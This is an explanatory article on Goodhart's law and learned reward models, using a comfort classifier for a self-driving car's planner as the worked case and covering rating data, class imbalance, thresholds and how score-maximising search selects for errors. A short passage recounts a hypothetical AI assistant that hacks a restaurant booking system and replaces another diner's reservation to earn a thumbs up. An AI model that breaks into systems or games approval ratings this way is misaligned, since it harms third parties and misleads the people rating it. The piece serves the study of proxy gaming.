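# Learned proxy objectives and Goodhart's law: when a comfort classifier stands in for passenger comfort

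## Passenger comfort, proxies and Goodhart's law

A self-driving car's planner is the software that generates possible paths through the traffic ahead and chooses one for the car to follow. It chooses by comparing numbers, so anything its designers want it to consider must be expressed as a number. Time lost and distance to the next car are easy to calculate. Passengers can tell when a ride is uncomfortable, but nobody has written a formula that predicts from a path how they will feel. Engineers can try to get round this by asking passengers to rate rides, fitting a model that predicts the ratings, and letting the planner maximise the model's output. This approach is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody optimises it.

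Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who moved to Google DeepMind to work on AI safety, encountered this problem at Waymo, the robotaxi company where she spent one day a week for six years. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled worrying about what it means for the car to do well, how to define passenger comfort or driving that "doesn't freak people out", and when a car may cross a double line, which California law forbids but road conditions sometimes call for. She said roboticists used to pretend that they could simply write down the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome. They then turned to learning it from human feedback, which in her view did not solve the problem either.

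Dragan did not say that Waymo trained a comfort classifier, and no known published account describes a deployed car exploiting one. A planner that raises its comfort score while its passengers feel worse is still hypothetical, but researchers have documented similar failures in driving simulators, language models and molecule design.

### How a planner uses a comfort score

The planner compares trajectories. A trajectory is a planned path with a time for every point. The times matter as much as the path, since two cars can follow the same line through a bend with different timing and give their passengers very different rides. Speed is how fast the position changes, acceleration is how fast the speed changes, and jerk is how fast the acceleration changes, measured in metres per second cubed.

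*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that drove a real car in dense city traffic. The planner generates a varied set of trajectories, removes some with a simple safety filter, and scores the rest with a learned model. The car's low-level controller then follows the trajectory with the best score. The scoring model came from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what drivers value from how they drive, but a comfort score could be used instead.

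Comfort would seldom be alone there. In the simplest arrangement the planner adds up weighted terms:

score = w₁ × progress + w₂ × obedience to traffic rules + w₃ × comfort

Safety either acts as a filter beforehand or joins the sum with a very large weight. In an invented example, a car approaching a slowing lorry can brake late (progress 0.9, comfort 0.4) or early (progress 0.7, comfort 0.8), and both options are equally legal. If progress and comfort have equal weight, early braking wins by 1.5 to 1.3. If progress has three times the weight, late braking wins by 3.1 to 2.9. Late braking also wins with equal weights, by 1.6 to 1.5, if the comfort term wrongly gives it 0.7, even though nobody decided that progress mattered more.

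Safety and comfort can conflict. The robotaxi company Motional points out on an undated page about ride quality that when the vehicle ahead stops short, the safest response can be to brake fast and hard. This jolts the passengers. MIT Technology Review's *Should a self driving car protect a passenger or pedestrian* reported on researchers at Ryerson University in Toronto who treated the conflict as a problem with two objectives, one for the pedestrian and one for the passenger.

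Engineers have written comfort terms by hand for years. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) reviewed the criteria that might quantify perceived comfort and how planners build them into cost functions, the scores a planner tries to minimize. A Motional engineer says that jerk and acceleration are easy to measure, but that the sideways room passengers find comfortable is harder because it depends on the distance to the next vehicle, the shape of the road and whether a concrete wall runs alongside. The company's product lead adds that the industry has no standard for which situations matter most to riders.

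Hand-written scores for driving also tend to be flawed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to published work on reinforcement learning for driving, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They found nearly universal flaws, and they argue that the same checks apply to the cost functions of ordinary planners.

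Measuring how closely a car follows what a human driver did is a poor substitute for scoring its driving. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which introduces a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult driving segments, explains that the usual error metric compares a prediction with the one path the recorded car took, even though several different paths would have been reasonable in most situations. A comfortable trajectory can be far from the recorded one, so its comfort still has to be judged some other way.

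### Targets, proxies and learned scores

The target is what the designers want, here the passengers' comfort over the whole ride. A proxy objective is a measurable score that someone optimises in place of the target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalises the distinction. For a possible state of the world *s*, the goal *G*(*s*) gives its true value and the proxy *M*(*s*) gives its measured value. The decision-maker knows too little to act on *G* and so acts on *M*, for instance by accepting only states where *M* exceeds a threshold.

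A comfort classifier is a model that sorts trajectories into two classes, comfortable and uncomfortable, by outputting the probability that a trajectory is comfortable. The review *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a small forerunner fitted to live ratings from two participants on ten rides in San Francisco. People can use such a model's output simply as information. If a planner or a training process maximises the output instead, the same model serves as a reward model, the general name for a model of human judgements whose output is the score to maximise.

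Both jobs are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it judges. A classifier that learned from careful drivers on dry roads in Las Vegas may do poorly in a Boston winter. Weather and geography are familiar sources of shift, and engineers can plan for them. Optimisation is a less obvious source, because the planner itself causes the shift by searching for high scores.

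### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." For example, a central bank might notice that the money stock and the price level move together, and try to steer prices by holding the money stock at a chosen figure. Banks and borrowers then change their behavior, and the relation weakens.

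The version most people know has other authors. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave Goodhart's law as the claim that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure." A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took it up in a paper on the auditing of British universities. It was Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, who wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was examination results, and schooling has remained a stock illustration: *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post by researchers who study the effect, starts from a school that wants children to learn the material and can observe only their grades. (The word "target" is a trap for the reader here. Hoskin and Strathern mean the number that people aim at, which is the proxy objective. The target in the engineer's sense is the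 learning.)

Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's. According to Campbell's law, the more social decisions rely on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator and distort what it was meant to monitor.

Hoskin's rewording also made the claim stronger, because he wrote "every" where Goodhart had written "tend". The weaker claim suits a comfort classifier better, since optimising an imperfect proxy often does some good. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, refers to several recent attempts to separate the cases in which optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from those in which it does harm. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition allows for both. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and they sort such collapses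 into four kinds by mechanism.

### Three uses of one classifier

Whether a comfort classifier is good enough depends on how it is used. Suppose an operator uses it to count last month's uncomfortable rides. Nobody chose those rides for their scores, so if they resemble the rides the classifier was trained on, its test accuracy is a fair guide to its accuracy on them, and its mistakes make the count slightly wrong.

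A planner might instead use the classifier to choose among a few candidate trajectories generated by another process, such as five ordinary ways of approaching a junction. The car drives the chosen trajectory, so a classifier mistake can now make the ride less comfortable. At worst, the car drives the least comfortable of the five ordinary trajectories.

In the third use, the score is the objective of training or search. The planner repeatedly adjusts a trajectory to raise the score, or engineers tune the planner until its trajectories score well. The classifier then influences which trajectories it judges, so its accuracy in testing no longer applies to them.

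Even if a classifier's accuracy stays at 99.9 percent, its errors matter more when the car chooses from more trajectories. Suppose it misjudges one trajectory in every 1,000, and that trajectory is uncomfortable but scores higher than any comfortable one. An operator using the classifier to assess 1,000 finished rides would miscount one. If the car picks the highest-scoring of five candidates, the chance that it picks a mistake is about 0.5 percent. If the car searches a million trajectories, roughly 1,000 will be mistakes, all ranked at the top, and it is practically certain to drive one of them.

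The example assumes the worst case, in which the classifier's mistakes receive the highest scores. If they had received middling scores, the search would not have selected them. The error that matters is therefore the error among the highest scores, not the average error. But the example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the million trajectories come from the same population as the test rides. Nothing keeps a search for high scores among familiar cases. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a learned relation holds approximately in the region where it was observed, and selection pushes away from that region.

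Dragan's talk describes two ways this happens. Something bad may be absent from the training data, so the reward model has not learned to penalise it. Or a feature may be good in small amounts and bad in large ones, while the training data contain only small amounts. Her example of the second was a chatbot that learns that users like a few emojis and ends up putting them in everything. Similarly, a comfort classifier trained on rides without very long gaps could learn that a longer gap to the car in front is better, and go on to favour gaps so large that other drivers keep cutting in.

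Goodhart himself later helped model this problem. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), a statistician fits a linear prediction to error-free historical data and publishes it. People who want a high prediction then shift their own measured characteristics, at a cost. Let β be the weight of one characteristic in the prediction, and let a shift of size *a* cost (*c*/2)*a*². The net gain, β*a* − (*c*/2)*a*², is largest when *a* = β/*c*. This shift raises the prediction by β²/*c* without changing the actual outcome. With β = 2 and *c* = 4, people shift by 0.5 and the prediction is too high by 1. The bias appears when people respond to the model, and it is largest for characteristics that have a large weight and cost little to change.

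The analogy with a planner is imperfect. Hennessy and Goodhart's agents alter only the measurement, whereas a planner alters the ride, and many changes that raise a comfort score, such as braking earlier, do make passengers more comfortable. The bias comes from the changes that affect the score but do nothing for passengers. Hennessy and Goodhart's remedy also applies only partly to a planner. A statistician who knows the costs can calculate the bias in advance and, in this version of the model, subtract it from the prediction as a constant. This corrects the forecast but would not correct a planner's choice, because subtracting the same amount from every trajectory's score leaves the same trajectory ranked highest.

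### Two gaps between score and comfort

There are two places where a comfort score can come away from comfort. If all three quantities sit on one scale,

score − comfort = (score − rating) + (rating − comfort)

where the rating is what the passenger did say about the trajectory, or would have said.

The last gap is between passengers' comfort and their own ratings of it. Motional's product lead describes riders who complain that the car was going too fast when it was doing 35 miles per hour. The road had narrowed between parked cars, which made 35 feel faster. These riders were uncomfortable but misidentified the cause, and a model trained on their explanation would learn to slow down on wide roads as well. Riders also disagree, and a trip that one finds pleasant is too aggressive for another.

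Ratings can mislead even when sincere and specific. Dragan imagines a user asking an AI assistant for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation, and the user, who sees only a confirmed table, gives it a thumbs up. Similarly, a passenger who rates each minute of a ride as it passes might approve of every minute and still feel sick at the end.

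Dragan's earlier talk, *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), explains why this gap is hard to allow for. She describes the reward function as being inside the person's head, where no machine can observe it, and treats feedback as evidence about it. Interpreting that evidence requires a model of how people turn what they want into what they say. The usual model assumes that people are rational apart from some random noise. She called that assumption useful and "completely wrong", and reported theoretical results in which a tiny error in the model of the person, in just the wrong place, ruins the learned reward. She also reported that improving the model is guaranteed to improve the learned reward under assumptions that she thought were almost true of people.

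The other bracket, between the classifier's output and the rating, is an ordinary prediction error, and more rated rides will usually shrink it. They don't shrink the first gap, between the rating and the passenger's comfort, because a classifier that predicted every rating perfectly would still reproduce every mistake in the ratings.

People who argue about Goodhart's law sometimes have different problems in mind. In the forum exchange *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant maintains that the law concerns generalisation and that an approximation has no Goodhart problem as long as it is accurate everywhere. The other recalls deciding at the age of 20 to maximise the number of pages read per day, and drifting towards lighter and faster books. The page count presumably remained accurate, but it had stopped being a good sign of worthwhile reading. Both participants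 can be right if "accurate everywhere" means accurate about the target, but a classifier trained on ratings has no direct access to the target.

The error in predicting ratings is easier to check than the gap between ratings and comfort. Engineers can have passengers ride the trajectories that the planner chose and compare their ratings with the classifier's scores. They have no direct way to compare ratings with comfort, because any new evidence about comfort is another measurement. For example, the biometric signals that Motional uses to pinpoint the moments that unsettle its riders are also proxies.

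## How rated rides become a comfort classifier

Engineers build a comfort classifier by collecting rides, having passengers rate them, and reducing each ride to a few measured features. They then train a model to predict the ratings from the features, choose a threshold between comfortable and uncomfortable, and test the model on rides left out of training. Every step loses some information about how the passengers felt, and the planner can only optimise for the information that remains.

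Ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Recordings of human driving are plentiful, but using them in place of ratings requires assuming that whatever a human driver did was comfortable.

### Why human driving is no substitute for ratings

People may not want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this in a simulator. Fifteen students first drove a track with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or turning at a light. In a second session, they rode as passengers through some of the same tasks in four styles: their own, a defensive one, an aggressive one and another participant's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants would not recognise their own driving.

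Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, although only two of the four test tasks showed a significant effect separately. They also tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs, with a correlation of 0.86 between the defensiveness of the two. But on each task between 46 and 67 percent picked the wrong style as their own, and the correlation between believed and actual style was only 0.40. One participant, shown a replay of their own lane change, said the car had left more room than they would have.

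The study was small, the simulator had a projection screen but no motion, and participants could choose only the best of four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The 0.86 correlation may also arise because people assume that any style they like is their own. Either way, a recording of someone's driving is a poor label for their comfort as a passenger. Asking people to demonstrate the ride they want may not work either, since Basu and colleagues suspect that many could not produce it.

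### Collecting rides

A stationary simulator is cheap and safe, but its passengers feel no acceleration. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance in simulated motorsport, asked participants how "smooth" the drive was rather than how comfortable, because people find it hard to judge comfort without feeling the motion. The researchers also worried that participants would confuse "comfortable" with "confident". A simulator on a moving platform reproduces some of the motion, and a real car on a closed track provides all of it, but the track lacks ordinary traffic and the unease it causes.

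Motion sickness is especially hard to learn from rated rides. *Comfort-Oriented Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rajesh, Zheng and Shyrokau, 2023) uses a formula instead, because collecting labels would have meant exposing many people to sickening motion, and people differ so much in susceptibility that the labels would have been unreliable. Researchers who do collect ratings often use clips of about 30 seconds, but sickness builds up over a much longer ride. A classifier trained on such clips can learn to rate hard braking as unpleasant and still be very poor at predicting nausea.

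### Obtaining ratings

Su, Brooks and Jia (2023), in *Development and Evaluation of Comfort Assessment Approaches for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared two rating methods. The first was a hand-held button that passengers press harder the more uncomfortable they feel, which gives a continuous reading. The second was a phone app with a seven-point slider. Ten participants, nine of them men and all with an engineering background, sat in a stationary simulator and watched 27 clips that varied in acceleration, braking, sideways movement and the distance at which the car stopped short of an obstacle. In each of two rounds, they rated every clip, first with the button and then with the app. Because some people press harder than others, the researchers fitted a separate curve for each participant to convert force into a rating on the seven-point scale.

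The researchers measured repeatability by dividing the lower of a participant's two ratings of a clip by the higher, so identical ratings give 1. The app averaged 0.82 and the button 0.74. Merging the seven levels into three raised these averages to 0.92 and 0.87.

The study also gives results for two levels, the kind of label a two-class classifier learns from. The app again averaged 0.92. With only levels 1 and 2, a pair of ratings scores 1 if they match and 0.5 if they differ, so an average of 0.92 means that participants changed their rating on about 16 percent of the clips. One participant never did, and another did on about 40 percent. If each rating departs from the participant's usual one independently and at the same rate, that rate is about 9 percent, so even a classifier that always predicted each participant's usual rating would fail to match about 9 percent of the labels.

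The comparison leaves out the button's main advantage, which is that passengers can use it during the ride. Participants used both methods only after each clip had ended. Su and Jia (2024), in *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles*, had 20 people press the button throughout journeys of three to five minutes on a moving simulator, which produced more than 40,000 readings per person. They then standardised the readings:

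discomfort rating = (force − the participant's mean force) / the participant's standard deviation

This removes differences in how hard people press, but also real differences in comfort, because a passenger who was miserable throughout and one who hardly minded both end up with an average of zero.

Ratings from a real car have other problems. In *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals*, Scharringa (2025) analysed an experiment that Siemens ran on a proving ground in Germany with 32 passengers aged 18 to 82. An expert driver posed as the automated system. Each passenger rode four laps, which alternated between calm and aggressive driving. The five scenarios included roadworks, a pedestrian crossing and another car cutting in. Passengers answered three questions on a five-point scale after most scenarios, and electrodes on their fingers recorded skin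 conductance, which rises with arousal.

Aggressive driving clearly lowered the ratings, with correlations ranging from −0.69 to −0.79. When Scharringa analysed each style separately, however, nearly all the significant correlations among ratings, skin conductance and vehicle motion disappeared. The data could distinguish a calm ride from an aggressive one but were little help in determining which of two calm rides was better. A planner has to make that second kind of comparison when it chooses among several reasonable trajectories.

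Some passengers also rated aggressive scenarios "very comfortable" or "very safe". Scharringa suspects politeness or some other bias. The wording may have contributed too, because the question meant to measure general comfort asked passengers how *safe* they had felt. Someone who trusted the driver but disliked the cornering could honestly give a high rating.

### Turning rides into features

The model's inputs must be things engineers can compute for a planned trajectory as well as for a finished ride. This rules out skin conductance, since nobody has yet ridden the trajectories the planner is comparing. Most comfort features are therefore measures of motion, calculated from successive positions and speeds. If a car slows from 10 to 9.8 m/s in a tenth of a second, its acceleration is −2 m/s². If its acceleration in the next tenth is −2.3 m/s², the jerk is −3 m/s³.

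One way to use these numbers is to set limits. *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (Bae, Moon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the Occupant's Preference Metric, which defines the region of sideways and lengthwise acceleration that a passenger prefers and a maximum jerk. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler et al., 2026) uses the metric's driver profiles to restrict what a learned driving policy may do. The profiles include public transport, normal and aggressive, and each lies strictly inside the next. The driving profiles allow harder braking than acceleration, because people tolerate braking better. *Standards for Passenger Comfort in Automated Vehicles* (De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) also bases comfort standards on acceleration and jerk.

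Limits are easy to check, but they treat every trajectory inside the region as equally good. Some driving benchmarks score comfort in the same pass-or-fail way. The common alternative is a running total. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* gives it as

cost = w₁ ∫ a² dt + w₂ ∫ j² dt

where *a* is acceleration, *j* is jerk, and the weights set their relative importance. A total loses the difference between short and long discomfort. Braking at 4 m/s² for one second and at 1 m/s² for 16 seconds both add 16 to the first integral, though passengers would hardly confuse the two. The same review found few studies that had tested such assumptions on live subjects.

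Other losses come from what engineers leave out. *Learning Accurate, Comfortable and Human-like Driving* (2019) lists apparent safety and controllability among the ingredients of comfort, then narrows the problem to motion because some of the others are hard to quantify. Apparent safety matters more with an automated driver, because its quick reactions may let it pass obstacles at distances that would frighten a passenger. Processing the motion data also discards information. To suppress sensor noise, Scharringa filtered out changes in acceleration faster than about one cycle per second before computing jerk, so a brief jolt would barely show up in the result.

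Motion sickness needs its own feature, because it depends on how slowly the car sways as well as how strongly. ISO 2631-1, the international standard on human exposure to whole-body vibration, defines a motion sickness dose value:

MSDV = ( ∫₀ᵀ a_w(t)² dt )^½

Here *T* is the length of the exposure, and *a_w* is the vertical acceleration after a filter has weighted each frequency by how readily it makes people sick. Suppose the weighted acceleration has a root mean square of 0.5 m/s² over 20 minutes. The dose is 0.5 × √1200, or about 17. The standard uses a third of the dose as a rough estimate of the percentage of unadapted adults who would vomit, which here is about 6 percent. The same motion for 30 seconds gives a dose of 2.7 and an estimate below 1 percent, which also suggests that a classifier can learn little about sickness from short clips.

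Researchers validated this dose for vertical motion, mainly at sea, but Rajesh and colleagues cite a study that attributed car sickness mainly to low-frequency sideways acceleration and found no significant link with vertical motion. Sensitivity to vertical motion peaks near 0.2 cycles per second, while sensitivity to sideways motion is roughly constant from 0.03 to 0.25 and declines at higher frequencies. Engineers who want a dose for cars therefore have to keep the equation's form and change the weighting.

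### Two comfort formulas, two ways of driving

Two plausible comfort measures may rank most ordinary rides alike and still lead a planner to drive differently. Rajesh and colleagues trained two agents by reinforcement learning to drive a simulated 100-metre road with one bend. Both received the reward

R = −(W*T* + *D*)

where *T* is travel time, *W* sets its importance, and *D* is the integral of squared lengthwise and sideways acceleration. For the first agent *D* counted all acceleration equally. For the second, filters made *D* count mainly the slow accelerations that cause nausea.

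The researchers then scored both agents on the filtered measure over 10,000 random roads. The first agent averaged 19.61 and the second 17.73, or 9.6 percent lower. Their travel times differed by less than 1 percent. The motion sickness dose takes a square root, so on that scale the difference would be about 5 percent.

In one test case, the second agent took the bend with less sideways acceleration and made up the time by changing speed more sharply before and after it. Its speed ranged from 6.4 to 11.5 metres per second, against 7.0 to 9.7 for the first agent. It also moved some of its sideways acceleration from the frequencies that the filter penalised to higher ones between 0.3 and 0.9 cycles per second. The researchers wanted this shift because the higher frequencies cause less sickness. A passenger who rarely gets motion sick but hates hard braking might still prefer the first agent.

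The 9.6 percent difference is in a computed score that the second agent was trained to minimise. No passengers rode with either agent, so the result does not show that anyone would feel less sick, but it does show that the choice of comfort measure changes how the car drives. A team's planner would take bends differently depending on whether the team trained its classifier mostly on features like the first agent's or the second's.

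### Training when discomfort is rare

Training fits the model's weights so that its output matches the ratings. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the probability that a trajectory with features *x* is comfortable is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

and training adjusts *b* and *w* to minimise the average of −log *p* over the comfortable rides and −log(1 − *p*) over the uncomfortable ones. Neural networks replace the weighted sum *w·x* with something more flexible but usually minimise the same quantity.

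Every ride counts equally in that average, and most rides are comfortable. Competent drivers seldom make their passengers uncomfortable, and researchers have good reasons not to do so on purpose. Even on the Siemens proving ground, where half the laps were deliberately aggressive, most ratings were positive. A model can therefore do well in training while learning very little about discomfort.

Ordinary accuracy hides this. Suppose passengers found 50 of 1,000 rides uncomfortable, and a classifier gives these invented results:

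| | Classified uncomfortable | Classified comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger uncomfortable | 40 | 10 |
| Passenger comfortable | 95 | 855 |

The classifier is right about 895 rides, an accuracy of 89.5 percent. A rule that calls every ride comfortable would be right about 950, or 95 percent, but would detect no uncomfortable rides. Recall and precision distinguish the classifier from this rule. Recall is the share of uncomfortable rides that the classifier catches, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of rides flagged as uncomfortable that actually are, here 40 of 135, or 30 percent.

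The 95 false alarms make a planner reject comfortable trajectories, so it may drive more cautiously than it needs to. The 10 missed cases are more dangerous when the planner searches for comfortable trajectories, because the classifier labels them comfortable and the planner can choose them.

Kretzschmar, Pichler and Beggiato (2022), in *Detection of Discomfort in Automated Driving via Stochastic Approximation*, encountered this problem with real data. In a driving simulator, the automated car repeatedly approached a truck 20 km/h slower than itself and began to brake only about 9 metres behind it. Participants reported discomfort with a hand lever, and the researchers counted any pressure on it as discomfort. Their model predicted the lever signal from pupil size, heart rate, blinking and head movement, using data from 20 people. A planner could not use the model directly because its inputs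 were bodily measurements rather than trajectories, but the data had the same imbalance.

Tested on each person in turn after training on the others, the model averaged 67.2 percent accuracy, 64.3 percent recall and 27.0 percent precision, so nearly three in four of its predictions of discomfort were false. Those averages imply that discomfort made up roughly 16 percent of the data, which means a rule that always predicted comfort would have been about 84 percent accurate. The model was still more useful than that rule, because the rule would have detected no discomfort.

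Scharringa's results show the same effect. A neural network used vehicle motion to predict how comfortable passengers had found the car's movement. It predicted the exact rating 33.8 percent of the time, while always guessing the most common rating was right 35.3 percent of the time. But the network's recall, averaged over the five ratings, was 32.6 percent, compared with 20 percent for the constant guess, so it had learned a little about the rarer ratings.

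Engineers can compensate for the rarity of uncomfortable rides by giving them more weight. Kretzschmar and colleagues repeated discomfort data in training until the two classes were equal in size, and Scharringa generated synthetic examples by interpolating between real ones. Neither method adds data from new uncomfortable rides, so if the original data contain no sudden swerves, the model will not learn about them.

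Training one classifier on ratings from several passengers can also hide their disagreements. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests three synthetic passengers. Alice's score depends only on speed, even if she is getting sick. Bob's score falls steadily with acceleration and sickness, and Zoey's reacts sharply once her sickness passes a threshold. If a classifier learns from all three at once, it may give a fast trajectory that only Alice likes a comfort probability of about one third. It could give the same probability to a trajectory that every passenger is a little doubtful about.

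Evidence on whether to train a model for each passenger is mixed. Kretzschmar and colleagues' individual models reached 87.5 percent accuracy on their training data but generalised poorly, with a recall of 28 percent in one test. Each model had only a few minutes of data from one drive. Scharringa began with a model trained on many passengers and adjusted its last layer for each passenger using four pairs of their rides. Exact accuracy on the movement question, predicted from vehicle motion, rose from 33.8 to 49.2 percent. Part of that gain may come from learning which answer a passenger habitually gives, because someone who says "very comfortable" to nearly everything is easy to predict.

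### Choosing a threshold and testing the result

The classifier outputs a probability, and engineers must decide how much risk of discomfort to accept. If driving an uncomfortable trajectory is ten times as bad as rejecting a comfortable one, the car should reject any trajectory whose probability of discomfort is above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent.

That rule needs accurate probabilities, and balancing the training data distorts them. Suppose 16 percent of real rides are uncomfortable, but engineers train the model on equal numbers of comfortable and uncomfortable rides. The model now overestimates the odds of discomfort by a factor of 0.84/0.16, or 5.25. When it gives a trajectory a 50 percent chance of discomfort, the actual chance is 16 percent, and the 9 percent threshold corresponds to an output of about 34 percent. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common discomfort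 is on the roads where the car will drive, which they can't learn from a test track full of staged near misses.

Another threshold entered the labels before training, when somebody decided which ratings count as uncomfortable. Under Kretzschmar and colleagues' rule, slight unease and real fright both get the label 1. A planner that maximises the classifier's comfort score therefore maximises the chance that a passenger finds the ride acceptable, even if only barely. If all ten passengers would find one trajectory just acceptable, while nine would love another and the tenth would find it slightly uncomfortable, the first gets the higher score.

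The last step is to test the classifier on data it has not seen. If rides by the same passenger appear in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognising that passenger's habits. Scharringa avoided this by training on 21 passengers, using five more to decide when to stop training, and testing on another five, then repeating the process with different groupings. All the passengers rode through the same five scenarios in the same two styles, so the test measures how well the classifier handles new people but not the new trajectories that a planner produces.

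## How a planner finds trajectories that are wrongly scored as comfortable

When a planner searches for trajectories with high comfort scores, some of the trajectories it finds score well only because the classifier is wrong about them. In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi carries a passenger along a worn main road for half an hour at 90 km/h. Road crews have patched the surface alternately in the left and right wheel tracks, and every patch jolts the car. The comfort classifier learned from 30-second clips that passengers rated. Its inputs are peak acceleration, peak jerk, the jolts predicted from a map of the road surface, and the lane the car is in. Every second, the planner generates trajectories for the next eight seconds, and the car starts to follow the one with the highest score.

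All four of Manheim and Garrabrant's kinds of Goodhart effect (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) can occur on this ride. Regressional and extremal effects require only selecting trajectories by score. A causal effect requires an action that changes the situation. Only an adversarial effect requires another agent with goals of its own.

### Selecting for the score also selects for error

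In the regressional case the classifier has no systematic bias, only random error, and it still overrates the trajectory that wins. Let each candidate's score be

M = G + ε

where G is its true comfort and ε is an error independent of G. Let both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One unit is then one standard deviation of comfort among the candidates.

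Variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, derives the expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws. If F(y) is the probability that one draw falls below y, all 1,000 fall below y with probability F(y)¹⁰⁰⁰. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and numerical integration then gives a mean of 3.241. The highest of 1,000 scores therefore averages 3.241 × √2, or about 4.58.

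G and ε have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each makes up half of any given total:

expected G, given M = m, is m/2

The winning trajectory's expected comfort is therefore about 2.29, and the other 2.29 of its score is error. If the planner had been able to choose by actual comfort, the winner's expected comfort would have been 3.24.

The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates. The expected maxima for 5 and 100 draws come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The expected maximum for a million draws comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

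| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected comfort | Expected comfort of the most comfortable candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.87 |

Searching more candidates makes the highest score more misleading, but it also makes the ride more comfortable. With 1,000 candidates, the highest-scoring trajectory has only about a one in a thousand chance of being less comfortable than the average candidate. If regressional error were the only problem, the car should still drive that trajectory.

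A more accurate classifier narrows the gap between the winner's score and its actual comfort. If the error has standard deviation σ, comfort makes up 1/(1 + σ²) of the winning score on average, and the winner's expected comfort with 1,000 candidates is 3.241/√(1 + σ²). Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 raises expected comfort from 2.29 to 2.90, and doubling it to 2 lowers expected comfort to 1.45. These figures assume a bell curve. If very large errors are much more common than in a bell curve, searching more candidates may add almost no comfort.

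Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect in decision analysis. Someone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed. They propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means halving every score. Like Hennessy and Goodhart's correction, this fixes the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a familiar trajectory's score of 3, with an error variance of 0.25, shrinks to 2.4, while an unfamiliar trajectory's score of 4, with an error variance of 4, shrinks to 0.8.

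### Errors too rare to show up in testing

Rare but extreme errors can do more harm, like the misjudged trajectories in the earlier example that outscored every comfortable one. Suppose such false top scorers make up only one candidate in 10,000. If the planner examines *n* independent candidates, its chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This is about 1 percent for 100 candidates, 63 percent for 10,000 and more than 99.99 percent for 100,000.

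Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A test set of 1,000 rides drawn from the same population has a 90 percent chance of including no ride wrongly given a top comfort score. Engineers would need about 30,000 rated rides for a 95 percent chance of including one. The rating studies described earlier had between 10 and 32 participants.

The planner also repeats its search every second. With 100 candidates per search, it examines 180,000 during the half-hour ride and should find about 18 false top scorers. The candidates are not really independent, because one second of a main road is much like the next, so the errors would tend to cluster, with none on most rides and long runs on a few. A bad choice repeated for half an hour can ruin the ride, while one that the planner replaces a second later may cause no more than a jolt.

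### A gentle sway that makes passengers ill

On the patched road, the planner discovers that it can steer around the patches. The car drifts left to avoid one and right to avoid the next, and completes a full weave every five seconds, or 0.2 times a second. Suppose its sideways acceleration peaks at 0.8 m/s². For a smooth, regular sway of frequency *f* and peak acceleration *A*,

peak jerk = 2π*fA* = 2π × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.0 m/s³

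distance moved to each side = *A*/(2π*f*)² ≈ 0.5 m

The car stays in its lane and avoids the patches, and its peak jerk is a third of that in the earlier braking example. A passenger would probably rate any 30 seconds of this ride as comfortable, so the high score may predict that rating well, but the same passenger may feel sick after half an hour.

The motion sickness dose from ISO 2631-1 gives a rough estimate of how the effect builds up. The sway has a root mean square acceleration of 0.8/√2, or 0.57 m/s², and the standard's frequency weighting is close to 1 at 0.2 cycles per second. The dose is therefore 0.57 × √30, or about 3.1, after 30 seconds and about 24 after 30 minutes. Under the standard's rule of thumb, about 1 percent of unadapted adults would vomit after 30 seconds and about 8 percent after 30 minutes. Presumably many more would feel queasy.

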